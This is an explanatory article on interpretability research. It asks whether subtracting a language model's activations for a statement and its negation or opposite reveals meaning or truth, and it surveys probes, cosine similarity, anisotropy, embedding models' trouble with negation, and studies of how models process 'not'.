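# Reading a language model's meaning from negated and opposite prompts

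## What would it mean to read a statement's meaning from a direction?

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and computes how probable each possible next word is. In doing so, it computes many intermediate values, which anyone with a copy of the model can record. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these values represent. Some compare the values for a statement with those for the same statement with "not" inserted or a key word swapped for its opposite. They use the difference to try to identify the statement's meaning, its truth, or the model's assessment of it.

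In the simplest version of the proposal, we give a model the sentence "The city of Paris is in France" and record the list of numbers it computes at the end of the sentence. We do the same with "The city of Paris is not in France" and subtract the second list from the first. The sentences share almost every word, so whatever the model computes about Paris, cities or English word order should mostly cancel, and the remainder should come from the one difference in what the sentences claim. The proposal treats that remainder, or its direction, as the claim that the first sentence expresses.

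Earlier work has used this subtraction. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's internal numbers for "Hate" from those for "Love", and did the same with "I do not talk about weddings constantly" and its affirmative version. They added the difference to the model's internal numbers while it was generating text, which pushed the output towards affection or weddings. A list of numbers can steer output this way without recording what either sentence means. The classifier in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to reading meaning, because it works on the difference between a model's internal states for opposed statements. Its output is called "belief polarity", which assumes that the difference reflects what the model believes, but the subtraction alone doesn't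 establish that.

A sentence and its negation contradict each other but share nearly all their words, so the model's lists of numbers for them may also be nearly the same. How similar they are has to be measured. A small difference between the lists can come from many things besides meaning: the negated sentence is one word longer, its last word is one position later, and its phrasing is rarer. A large difference would not show that we have found the sentence's meaning either. If the subtraction works, it removes Paris and France, which are what the sentence is about. The remaining numbers might only indicate that the sentence contains a "not", and they would be the same for a sentence about penguins.

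### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each of the several dozen layers computes an internal state for every token (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). This state, called an activation, is a list of numbers, or vector. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) concentrates on LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta whose activations each have 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

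Information moves between positions through a mechanism called attention, which lets a position draw on earlier positions but not later ones. Both sentences in the Paris pair begin "The city of Paris is", so the activations over those words are identical at every layer, and subtracting them gives zero. Differences start at the next word. If each sentence ends with a full stop, that is the only position where the model can have taken the entire statement into account. The full stop is the same token in both sentences, so apart from the one-position shift caused by "not", any difference there must have come through attention from "not" or the words after it.

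The information could collect at the end of the statement, and Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether it does with a method called patching. They gave LLaMA-2-13B, an earlier Meta model, a prompt whose last statement placed Chicago in Canada, with "TRUE" or "FALSE" as the expected answer. They then replaced single activations with those the model computes when the city is Toronto, and measured how far the answer shifted towards "TRUE". Replacing the activation over the statement's last word or its full stop shifted the answer, and Bürger and colleagues give this result as their reason for reading the final token. Marks and Tegmark prefer the full stop because the activation over the last word sometimes reflects mainly the word itself. For example, statements that end in "China" can cluster together whether they are true or false.

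### Directions, probes and AUROC

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, and a second list of 4,096 numbers, $w$, specifies it. To project an activation $a$ onto the direction, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products:

$$w \cdot a = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_da_d$$

If $w$ has length 1, the result is how far along the line the point lies. For example, in two dimensions instead of 4,096, projecting the activation (2, 1) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A "truth direction" would be a $w$ that gives high numbers for true statements and low numbers for false ones, whatever the statements are about.

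The usual way to look for such a direction is to train a linear probe. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the formula as logits = $Wh + b$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns, and the logits are scores for the possible labels. A yes-or-no property needs only one score, so the probe is a projection plus a constant. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes collecting activations, attaching the correct label to each, fitting the classifier on these pairs, and testing it on examples not used in training. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) uses separate symbols for the model, $f$, and the probe, $g$. The distinction matters because a successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to recover the label, but not that the model itself recovers it.

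Marks and Tegmark also use a probe that requires no trial-and-error fitting. They subtract the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones to get $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. This is much like the Paris subtraction, with two differences. It groups activations by whether the statement is true, rather than by whether it contains "not". It also averages over many statements in each group, so the peculiarities of any one statement largely average out.

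Researchers often grade a direction by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly picked true statement scores higher than a randomly picked false one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and scores unrelated to truth give 0.5.

An AUROC near 0 shows that the information is present but its sign is wrong. Suppose three true statements score 1, 2 and 3, and three false ones score 4, 5 and 6. The true statement scores lower in all nine pairings of a true statement with a false one, so the AUROC is 0. Yet the scores separate the true statements from the false ones without error, and multiplying them all by −1 raises the AUROC to 1. Laubrock makes the point with a distinction from the psychology of judgment between the evidence and the criterion, which is how much evidence a judge demands before giving a particular answer. A bias towards one answer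 shifts the criterion equally for all texts and leaves the order of the evidence unchanged, so a judge with an AUROC below 0.5 must be relying on evidence that tends to rank the texts in reverse.

Correcting a reversed score requires knowing that it is reversed. For example, a direction might rank ordinary statements perfectly and statements with "not" exactly backwards. On an even mixture of the two, its AUROC may be about 0.5, no better than chance, although it separates the classes perfectly within each half.

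### Content, truth and belief

Bürger and colleagues use "polarity" to mean whether a statement is grammatically affirmative or negated. Polarity is independent of truth, as four sentences about Paris show.

| Statement | Polarity | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | affirmative | true |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | negated | false |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | affirmative | false |
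| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | negated | true |

The two France sentences form a contrast pair, and so do the two Japan sentences. A contrast pair is any two texts that differ only in a negation, an opposite word or an opposite answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the negated prompt differs from the positive one only by an inserted "not", "no" or "cannot".

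Suppose we subtract the negated statement's vector from the affirmative statement's vector in both pairs. For France this is true minus false, and for Japan it is false minus true, but the change in polarity is the same. If the two difference vectors point the same way, they reflect polarity. If they point opposite ways, they reflect something correlated with truth. Neither result contains France or Japan, so the subtraction gives a yes-or-no fact about the sentence rather than its meaning.

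Recovering the content of a sentence is a different task. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* describes an experiment that uses separate probes to predict the subject, verb and object from the activation over the full stop. This is a reading of the content, or much of it. But "not" changes none of these parts, so probes of this kind should give the same answers for a sentence and its negation. A full reading of a negated statement would also need the polarity and the part of the sentence that "not" applies to. "Everybody didn't leave", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015), can mean that nobody left or that some people stayed.

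Truth depends on the world as well as on the sentence. "The city of Paris is in Japan" is clear but false, and one can understand a sentence whose truth nobody knows. A reading of truth also discards the sentence's content. Marks and Tegmark include the true statement "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", and a truth detector should give the same verdict on that and on the statement that Paris is not in Japan, even though they are about different things. They limit "truth" to factuality and use simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous statements.

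Their larger aim is to find out whether a model believes a statement, but their choice of easy statements makes this harder. A label for "true" and a label for "the model takes this to be true" differ only where the model is wrong, so training data that the model gets right can't determine which of the two a probe follows. Processing a sentence also doesn't commit a model to it, just as reading one aloud doesn't commit a person to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a negation can appear inside an "if" clause without anybody denying anything.

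Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, stays neutral on the dispute over what would count as belief in a language model and sets out conditions for representation, a more modest notion. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, if the system can exploit that information, if exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and if the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. "Information" here means $I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, the uncertainty about $X$ minus the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink at the factory that printed it, though a person navigating by the map exploits only the information about the streets. A probe with an AUROC close to 1 or 0 establishes that an activation carries information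 about truth, but finding out whether the model exploits that information requires interventions on the model.

Yetman also allows that someone who aligns the map's compass the wrong way round and reliably gets lost still has a map. Laubrock similarly distinguishes what a language model's states represent from the readout, the step that turns those states into an answer. A bad readout can produce bad answers even when the states contain good information.

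### "Not hot" and "cold"

The opposing prompt can negate the original statement ("the soup is not hot") or use an opposite word ("the soup is cold"), but the two are not interchangeable. Philosophers since Aristotle have called a statement and its negation contradictories, which cannot both be true or both be false. "Hot" and "cold" are contraries, which cannot both be true of the soup but are both false if it is lukewarm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) uses the example of a dog, which cannot be both black and white but may be neither.

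If exactly one member of a pair must be true, then learning whether one is true settles whether the other is. That inference fails with hot and cold, because something can be neither. A statement also has many contraries, while its contradictories always have the same truth value, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Peter Geach. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" has a contrary that puts Paris in Japan, another that puts it in Spain, and another that puts it in Peru. Turner and colleagues mention both hate and indifference as opposites of love. Subtracting hate gives a different vector from subtracting indifference, and logic alone doesn't determine which, if either, is the meaning of "love".

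Negating a sentence leaves less room for choice than picking an opposite, but the negated sentence often carries less information than the original. Learning that Paris is in France rules out every other country, while learning that it is not in Japan rules out only one. So even a method that perfectly recovered the content of both sentences would not find their contents equal and opposite.

Ordinary usage blurs the line further. People who call someone "not happy" usually mean that the person is rather unhappy, which is a contrary, whereas "not sad" tends to be meant literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this asymmetry to politeness. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so its activations for "not happy" might reasonably resemble those for "unhappy" because of how people use English, rather than because of a failure of logic. Grammatical polarity is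 also an imperfect guide to meaning. The logician Gottlob Frege listed "Christ is immortal", "Christ lives forever", "Christ is mortal" and "Christ is not immortal", and asked which of these thoughts was affirmative and which negative.

Even the rule that one of two contradictories must be true has disputed cases. Aristotle worried about "There will be a sea-battle tomorrow" and its negation, since neither may be true yet. Philosophers disagree about whether "The king of France is not bald" is true, false or neither, because there is no such king. People also often accept that a man is neither tall nor not tall, and "hot" is surely vague in the same way. Statements about which city is in which country avoid nearly all of these problems, so they are a good place to start, but results from them may not carry over to statements about hot soup.

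## How similar are a sentence and its opposite inside a language model?

Researchers usually measure the closeness of two activations by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the same sum of products that defines a projection, and the bottom cancels out the vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Published cosines for a sentence and its negation are positive when the two differ only in a "not", and can exceed 0.9.

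Most of these figures come from text-embedding models, not chat models. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, and its developers train it to give texts with similar meanings vectors with a high cosine similarity. A chat model's training doesn't reward any particular cosine similarity between its activations, so a result about one kind of model may not hold for the other.

### Embedding models

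*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". The paraphrase has a human similarity rating of 0.96 out of 1. Across nine embedding models, the sentence's cosine similarity was 0.82 to 0.95 with the paraphrase and 0.93 to 0.97 with the negation. The negation was closer than the paraphrase in eight of the models, and the two were equally close in the ninth.

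Results over a whole dataset are less bleak than for that one sentence. Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, used a rule-based tool to negate the first sentence of each pair, and checked whether the original sentence was closer to its negation or to its partner. For pairs with little in common, rated below 0.2, the negation was closer in 99.27% of cases, averaged over eight models. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, it was closer in 51.57%. For paraphrases, rated above 0.8, the partner was closer in 77.25%, so the models still got the order wrong nearly a quarter of the time.

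Opposite words cause the same problem. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, compared other sentences with "Global warming is real" using MPNet, a popular embedding model. "Global warming is a hoax" had a cosine similarity of 0.81, higher than the 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real."

If the opposite of a sentence isn't found by reversing its vector, perhaps some other operation finds it. Bayiz, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of Communities against Low-Credibility Content in Social News Websites*, needed such an operation for a practical reason. They wanted to represent the opinion of a Reddit user who disagrees with a post, and had only the embedding of the post's title. They fitted an affine map, which multiplies the embedding by a matrix and adds a fixed vector:

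$$h(\neg S)\approx A\,h(S)+b$$

Here $h(S)$ is the 768-number embedding of a sentence, and $h(\neg S)$ is the embedding of a sentence that contradicts it. On pairs not used to fit the map, its predictions had an average cosine of 0.79 with the embeddings of the real contradicting sentences. Flipping the sign of $h(S)$ gave −0.12, slightly worse than the 0 that a vector at right angles would give.

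Flipping the sign of one vector flips the sign of the cosine, so −0.12 implies that the original sentences had an average cosine of only +0.12 with their opposites. That is far below Cao's figures, and the likely reason is the choice of pairs. Bayiz and colleagues describe theirs as human-written sentences about a common starting sentence, one of which follows from it while the other contradicts it. "A man is making music" and "A man is asleep" would be a pair of this kind, and they share few words. (Truong and colleagues describe the dataset differently, as sentences that GPT-3.5 negated while keeping the wording very close. An average of 0.12 would be surprising for sentences like that.)

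The 0.79 is decent evidence that one can predict an opposite's embedding from the original's, but not that negation is a simple operation, since a 768 by 768 matrix plus the added vector has about 590,000 adjustable values. Bayiz and colleagues also point out that a proper negation map should undo itself when applied twice, but they didn't require theirs to do so.

### Models that generate text

No one seems to have published layer-by-layer cosines between ordinary statements and their negations in a chat model. The closest substitute is a comparison of opposite emotions. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) had small open models write stories about 20 emotions, or read passages about them, and recorded activations from a middle layer. In the story-writing version, each emotion's vector is its average activation minus the average for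 neutral stories.

No pair of opposite emotions had a negative cosine in any model. The lowest value was 0.182, for "loving" and "hostile" in Mistral 7B. The lowest for "happy" and "sad" was 0.322, in the chat version of SmolLM2 1.7B, where the average over all pairs of emotions was 0.357. In that model, "happy" and "sad" were therefore only slightly less similar than the average pair.

The choice of what to subtract probably explains part of this. Happy and sad stories are both emotional, unlike neutral ones, so subtracting the neutral average leaves that shared emotional part in both vectors. A follow-up, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), instead subtracted the average over all 21 categories (the same 20 emotions plus "neutral"). The resulting vectors add up to zero, so at least one pair must have a negative cosine. That pair need not be happy and sad,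 but the lack of negative cosines after subtracting the neutral average is partly due to the subtraction and not only to the models.

Cosine similarity also depends on the layer. In SmolLM2, the average cosine between emotion vectors was 0.960 a quarter of the way through the model, 0.357 halfway, 0.407 at three quarters and 0.930 at the end. Jeong's explanation is that the early layers mostly carry information about the current token and the last ones about the next token, with the emotions most distinct in between. If statements and their negations follow a similar curve, we could learn very little about the model as a whole from a single cosine at one layer.

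### Why opposites are close together

The most obvious reason a sentence and its opposite get similar vectors is that they share most of their words. Many embedding models average the vectors of a text's tokens to get the vector for the whole text, so adding "not" to a ten-word sentence directly contributes only a small part of the average. The "not" can also change the vectors of the words around it, but those words still have the same subject matter.

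Opposite words occur in similar contexts, although they don't overlap like this. People write about hot soup and cold soup in much the same sentences. Truong and colleagues trace the problem to the distributional hypothesis, the idea that one can learn a word's meaning from the words near it. A model trained on this principle learns that "hot" and "cold" both describe temperature, but its training text provides much weaker evidence that they exclude each other.

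Singh, Goel and colleagues, in *Probing Negation in Language Models*, propose a cause specific to negation. In their example, "America" is a sensible way to complete both "The boy was born in ..." and "The boy was not born in ...", because the two sentences can be about different boys. Training text therefore contains many cases where adding "not" leaves the right answer unchanged. But a name like "Einstein" nearly always refers to the same person, so "Einstein likes to eat" and "Einstein does not like to eat" should have different completions. A model has to distinguish these cases, and the text rarely makes the difference explicit. Singh and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis by changing the training data.

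How close an embedding model should place a sentence and its negation also depends on what its developers want it to measure. In the human ratings that Cao used, 0.6 means that two texts are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information, and 0 means that they are on different topics. A sentence and its negation arguably deserve a fairly high score on that scale. A model that places "The horse is white" near "The horse is not white" is consistent with these ratings, and is useful to someone searching for texts about the colour of horses.

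### Anisotropy and baselines

The last cause is anisotropy, the tendency of activations in many models to point in roughly the same direction whatever the text is about. Anisotropy raises the cosine between any two sentences, even unrelated ones, so a high cosine between a sentence and its negation means little until we compare it with the cosine between unrelated sentences.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, provide a baseline. They fed 10,000 Wikipedia passages to three models, recorded the activation at the last token in each layer, and averaged the cosines between different passages. The average was about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and about 0.8 for Pythia-6.9B, and it changed little from layer to layer. A cosine of 0.85 between a statement and its negation would therefore be far above the baseline in Llama but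 only slightly above it in Pythia.

Baselines also vary for the same model. Jeong's follow-up measured anisotropy in twelve small models with 20 short neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." and "Paris is the capital of France." The values ranged from 0.491 to 0.997, and the chat version of Mistral 7B had the lowest. The base version was also tested, so its value was at least 0.491, more than double the figure Schulte and Rügamer report for it. The most obvious difference between the two measurements is the text used, since short declarative sentences that all end in a full stop resemble each other more than Wikipedia passages do. A fair baseline for "The city of Paris is in France" and its negation would therefore use statements of the same form about other cities, not arbitrary text.

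The emotion results need the same care. In the first study, Jeong found a baseline cosine of 0.808 in SmolLM2, compared with 0.322 for the happy and sad vectors, and treated the gap of 0.486 as a sign that those vectors carry real emotional structure. But the follow-up defines the baseline as a comparison of raw activations, while the emotion vectors have already had an average subtracted, which tends to lower cosines by itself. Some of the gap probably comes from the subtraction.

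Cosines stop being useful when anisotropy is extreme. The base version of Google's Gemma-3 1B had an anisotropy of 0.997, and its pattern of similarities between emotions correlated at only about 0.2 with that of every other model, including its own chat version. Jeong recommends treating comparisons as unreliable when anisotropy is above 0.95. The 0.997 may be partly an artefact, because Gemma's activations became numerically unstable in its later layers at the precision used.

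### A high cosine can hide a perfect distinction

Suppose that a model's activations have only two numbers. The first is large and the same for every sentence, and the second is 1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. A statement is then (10, 1) and its negation is (10, −1). Their cosine is

$$\frac{10\times 10+1\times(-1)}{\sqrt{101}\times\sqrt{101}}=\frac{99}{101}\approx 0.98$$

The two vectors are almost identical by cosine similarity, but a probe that checks whether the second number is above zero separates them without error. The largest numbers dominate the cosine because it sums over all of them, while a probe can put all its weight on one number.

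The example also helps explain why a sign flip failed for Bayiz and colleagues. Flipping (10, 1) gives (−10, −1), which has a cosine of −0.98 with the true opposite, (10, −1). The flip reverses both numbers, but the first represents what the sentences have in common and should stay the same. An affine map can reverse only the second number.

A common remedy for the large shared number is centring, which means subtracting a dataset's average activation from each activation in the dataset. The average of our two vectors is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Any two different vectors would give the same result, because centring $a$ and $b$ on their own average turns them into $(a-b)/2$ and $(b-a)/2$, which always point in opposite directions. Centring is informative only when the average comes from many sentences.

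To see what it does then, we can add a number for the topic, 3 for sentences about Paris and −3 for sentences about soup:

| Sentence | Activation | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, affirmative | (10, 3, 1) | (0, 3, 1) |
| Paris, negated | (10, 3, −1) | (0, 3, −1) |
| Soup, affirmative | (10, −3, 1) | (0, −3, 1) |
| Soup, negated | (10, −3, −1) | (0, −3, −1) |

Before centring, the Paris statement has a cosine of 0.98 with its negation and 0.84 with the affirmative soup statement, so most of the 0.98 is anisotropy. After centring, these cosines become 0.8 and −0.8. Centring on the whole dataset removes the component of 10 that all the sentences share, but it doesn't remove the topic, so the two Paris sentences are still close. Subtracting one member of a contrast pair from the other does remove the topic, though the difference may still contain something besides polarity.

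Real models resemble the example in that their activations show whether a sentence contains "not". Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect the word in RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two language models from 2019 and 2020 that fill in missing words. They trained it on 500 sentences and tested it on 2,000, averaging the activations over all the tokens in each sentence. In the final layer, the probe was right 98.5% of the time for RoBERTa and 98.4% for DeBERTa. The negated sentences are longer, so the probe might have detected length. To check, the researchers replaced "not" with a fixed random string of three characters, and accuracy dropped to 50%. When they replaced it with "actually", accuracy was 53% for RoBERTa and about 65% for DeBERTa, which suggests that the DeBERTa probe was detecting a little more than "not" itself.

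In a harder test, Singh and colleagues joined sentences into pairs and trained a second probe to tell pairs that contradict each other, such as "Germany is a member of NATO. Germany is not a member of NATO.", from pairs that agree. The number of times "not" appears can't separate the two groups along a single scale, because contradicting pairs have one and agreeing pairs have either none or two. The probe's accuracy in the final layer was 94% for RoBERTa and 98% for DeBERTa, compared with 55% and 50% at the input, before the layers had combined the words. These older models evidently did more with "not" than mark its presence, even if the sentences' vectors were similar overall.

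### When the whole vector counts

Methods that compare whole vectors still have trouble separating a sentence from its negation. A search system that ranks documents by cosine has no probe to pick out the second number, and neither does a clustering algorithm, which groups vectors by their closeness. In the four-sentence example, a sentence is at a distance of 2 from its own negation and 6 from the nearest sentence on the other topic, so clustering would separate the Paris sentences from the soup sentences but would not separate affirmative sentences from negated ones. Automatic grading is affected too. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023) report that BLEURT-20, a text-quality metric, gave a score of 0.67 to a sentence that paraphrased the reference answer but negated it.

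*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same space and matches them by the product of their vectors. For captions of the form "a dog", CLIP ranked photos with the named object above photos without it with an AUROC of 0.88. Captions of the form "no dog" produced nearly the same ranking, when they should have reversed it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, and with the "no" captions, photos without the object outscored photos with it only 11.2% of the time.

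And yet the negation is there in the caption's vector. Alshehri and colleagues subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many objects and found that the difference vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.62. Ranking photos by this direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.70, this time the right way round. They then split each negated caption's vector into the part that lies along the embedding of the object and the remainder, which carries the effect of "no":

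$$t = t_{\text{span}} + t_{\perp}$$

A photo's score is the sum of its scores on the two parts, and the object part varies so much more between photos that the remainder rarely changes the order. Multiplying the remainder by a large factor raised the proportion of correct rankings from 12% to about 66%. This failed for "neither A nor B" because the remainder pointed towards photos that contain the objects, and ranking by it alone was right only 17% of the time. The cosine between captions therefore can't be used to tell whether a small negation signal is outweighed or wrong.

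### Training embeddings to separate negations

Developers can train a model to distinguish a sentence from its opposite. In contrastive training, they give the model a sentence with one text that should be close to it and one that should be far away, then adjust the model so that the first has a higher cosine with the sentence than the second. Anschütz and colleagues trained MPNet further on 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them negations and half paraphrases. On a benchmark of deliberately damaged translations, the model's sensitivity to an added negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65, on a scale where substituting an unrelated sentence scores about 1. Its sensitivity to opposite words rose only from 0.07 to 0.24, although the training data included some.

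Truong and colleagues suspected that the negations in such datasets were too uniform. They had GPT-3.5 negate about 31,000 sentences in four ways, using "not", words like "no" and "never", prefixes like "un-", and opposite words. They then trained the model to place a sentence closer to a hedged version of it than to its negation, so "I will go to school" should be closer to "I will probably go to school" than to "I will not go to school". After this training, the cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the cosine between "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85.

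Truong and colleagues compared the original MPNet with both retrained versions. Higher is better throughout:

| Test | MPNet | Anschütz and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR (search with negation) | 8.10 | 18.08 | 40.56 |
| ExcluIR (search with exclusions) | 69.29 | 46.76 | 73.09 |
| General classification | 65.07 | 70.83 | 69.74 |
| General search | 43.10 | 36.12 | 35.75 |
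| General clustering | 43.69 | 38.45 | 36.88 |

Each NevIR item has two queries with opposite meanings and two documents, one for each query. A model gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so random guessing would score 25. The original MPNet scored 8.10. A score well below chance is expected from a model that gives both queries nearly the same vector, because it ranks the same document first both times and so gets one query wrong. A score of 40.56 is a big improvement, but the model still gets most items wrong.

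Both retrained models got worse at other tasks, losing about seven points on ordinary search and at least five on clustering. Truong and colleagues describe the overall performance as comparable, and the average over 56 general datasets did fall by less than two points, but search is a major use of embeddings. Some tradeoff of this kind seems hard to avoid with a single cosine, because pushing a sentence away from its negation also pushes it away from a text on the same topic. Versions of CLIP fine-tuned to handle negation or word order did worse still, scoring between 9.3% and 19.0% on the "no X" test that Alshehri and colleagues ran, all far below chance.

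Cao avoided this tradeoff by reweighting the model's output vectors and leaving the model unchanged. A cosine is a sum of contributions, one from each position in the two vectors. Cao calculated how much more each position contributes, on average, to the similarity of paraphrases than to the similarity of negations, and gave the helpful positions exponentially larger weights. This raised average accuracy at choosing between a paraphrase and a negation from 77.25% to 81.93%. In a harder test, the model has to find the right paraphrase among three candidates that mix negations with opposite words. Weights learned from 200 examples raised accuracy on that test from 59.22% to 73.74%, compared with 33% for guessing. Since the model hadn't changed, the improvement must have come from information already in its vectors. A system can also use the weights only for queries with a negation and keep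 the original vectors for everything else.

Chat models can compare texts without computing a cosine. Truong and colleagues put each NevIR query and both documents into a prompt for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024, and asked which document was more relevant. It scored 74.04 with no special training on negation, against 40.56 for their best embedding model. The comparison is uneven because Llama is far larger. But Llama also reads the query and the documents together, and its layers can act on the word "not" before the texts are reduced to single vectors.

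## How does a language model process the word "not"?

A probe can detect from a model's activations that a sentence contains "not", but that doesn't show how the model uses the word. Researchers mostly study this with prompts that the model completes or answers, because the output shows whether "not" had any effect.

One common account of how models recall facts doesn't explain negation. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", a model can get to "Italy" by addition, because "Colosseum" and "country" each raise that answer's score independently. Addition fails for "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The word "not" can go with any concept, so it doesn't raise the score of any particular animal, and "amphibian" raises the score of wrong answers such as "frog". The model has to combine the two words somehow.

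### Suppression and construction

*How Language Models Process Negation*, by Zhejian Zhou and three co-authors, describes two ways a model might process "not". Under suppression, the model raises the scores of animals in general, then lowers the scores of amphibians. Under construction, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that favours words such as "mammal", then combines this with "animal" to produce the answer. Similarly, a representation of "not gas" would favour "solid" and "liquid".

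Constructing a negated concept and suppressing the original one can lead to the same answer, but they leave different things in the activations. If a model constructs the negated concept, its activations contain a vector for that concept, which we might hope to read. If it only suppresses the original, they contain just the original concept's vector, and later processing reduces that vector's effect on the answer.

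Earlier work on language models mostly supported suppression. A layer's attention has several heads, each moving information between positions in its own pattern. Researchers had found heads that lower the scores of the words they attend to.

### Wrong answers that shift the right way

Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 questions in positive and negated versions, had GPT-4 add another 81, and put all 162 into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. In their example, "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" should continue with "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "dog". The word "indeed" keeps the two prompts the same length. They tested six open models of roughly 7 billion parameters each. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions.

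Each test compares the scores, or logits, that the model gives to the two candidate answers at the end of a prompt $P$:

$$\Delta(P)=\ell_P(\text{dog})-\ell_P(\text{frog})$$

The model is right on the negated prompt if $\Delta$ is above zero, and right on the positive prompt if $\Delta$ is below zero. Zhou and colleagues also measure sensitivity, the share of pairs in which $\Delta$ is higher for the negated prompt than for the positive one. For example, if $\Delta$ is −6 with "indeed" and −1 with "not", the model still answers "frog" to the negated prompt, but "not" has shifted its scores towards "dog".

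| Model | Positive accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy, later attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The models respond to "not" even though their accuracy is near 50%, the level expected from guessing: they shift their scores the right way in over 95% of pairs. Random variation in scores doesn't explain the shift, since none of 500 random choices of answer words produced an average shift as large as the real answers did. Averaging over several right and wrong answers raises negated accuracy to between 53% and 64%, so using a single answer per prompt makes the models look a little worse than they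 are.

OLMo 2's developers published copies of the model from different stages of its training, so Zhou and colleagues could track how its accuracy changed. Accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply, then rose and levelled off. A model answering at random would have stayed near 50%, so the fall suggests that OLMo 2 learned early on to associate "amphibian" with "frog" whatever else the prompt contained, and only partly corrected this later.

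The last column of the table shows the effect of disabling attention from some layer onwards. Zhou and colleagues did this by letting each position attend only to itself and the first token of the prompt, which carries no useful information. At the end of a prompt, the models already place 64% to 80% of their attention on those two positions, so this disturbs them less than deleting the heads would. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, so some later heads were restoring the un-negated answer after earlier layers had moved away from it.

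The best layer to start from was always past the halfway point, for example layer 17 of 32 in Llama, and by then accuracy on positive prompts had almost reached its normal level. Zhou and colleagues chose that layer using the same prompts on which they report the gains, so the gains are probably slightly overstated. With those heads disabled, the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so the heads can't be the only cause of the errors.

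### From "not" to the answer

In Llama 3.1 8B, "not" first affects the activation at the word it negates. By layer 4, a classifier using the activation at that position could distinguish "amphibian" from "not an amphibian" almost perfectly. In a two-dimensional projection, "not" shifted the activations in much the same direction regardless of the concept. The difference between the two activations at that position would therefore mostly represent whether the sentence is negated, and contain little information about amphibians.

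Attention in the middle layers then carries the combined information to the end of the prompt. To locate this step, Zhou and colleagues patched some layers' attention output from the positive prompt into the negated one and counted how often the preferred answer flipped. They also disabled attention in a few layers at a time. Both methods pointed to layers around 14. Disabling attention around layer 17 improved the answers, consistent with the earlier result, and disabling it much later made little difference.

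The researchers examined the middle layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an intermediate vector to show which words that vector favours. The attention output favoured "solid" when the prompt negated "gas", "America" when it negated "in Asia", and "inland" when it negated "located near the ocean". This is the best evidence for construction, because a model that only suppressed "gas" would not be expected to raise "solid" at this stage.

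Zhou and colleagues then took the ten most favoured words at each layer from 10 to 18 and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, mark those related to the negated concept. It marked at least one in more than 80% of prompts. Among the ten least favoured words, it marked some as related to the original concept in more than 30% of prompts. They conclude that models both construct the negated concept and suppress the original one, but that construction contributes more.

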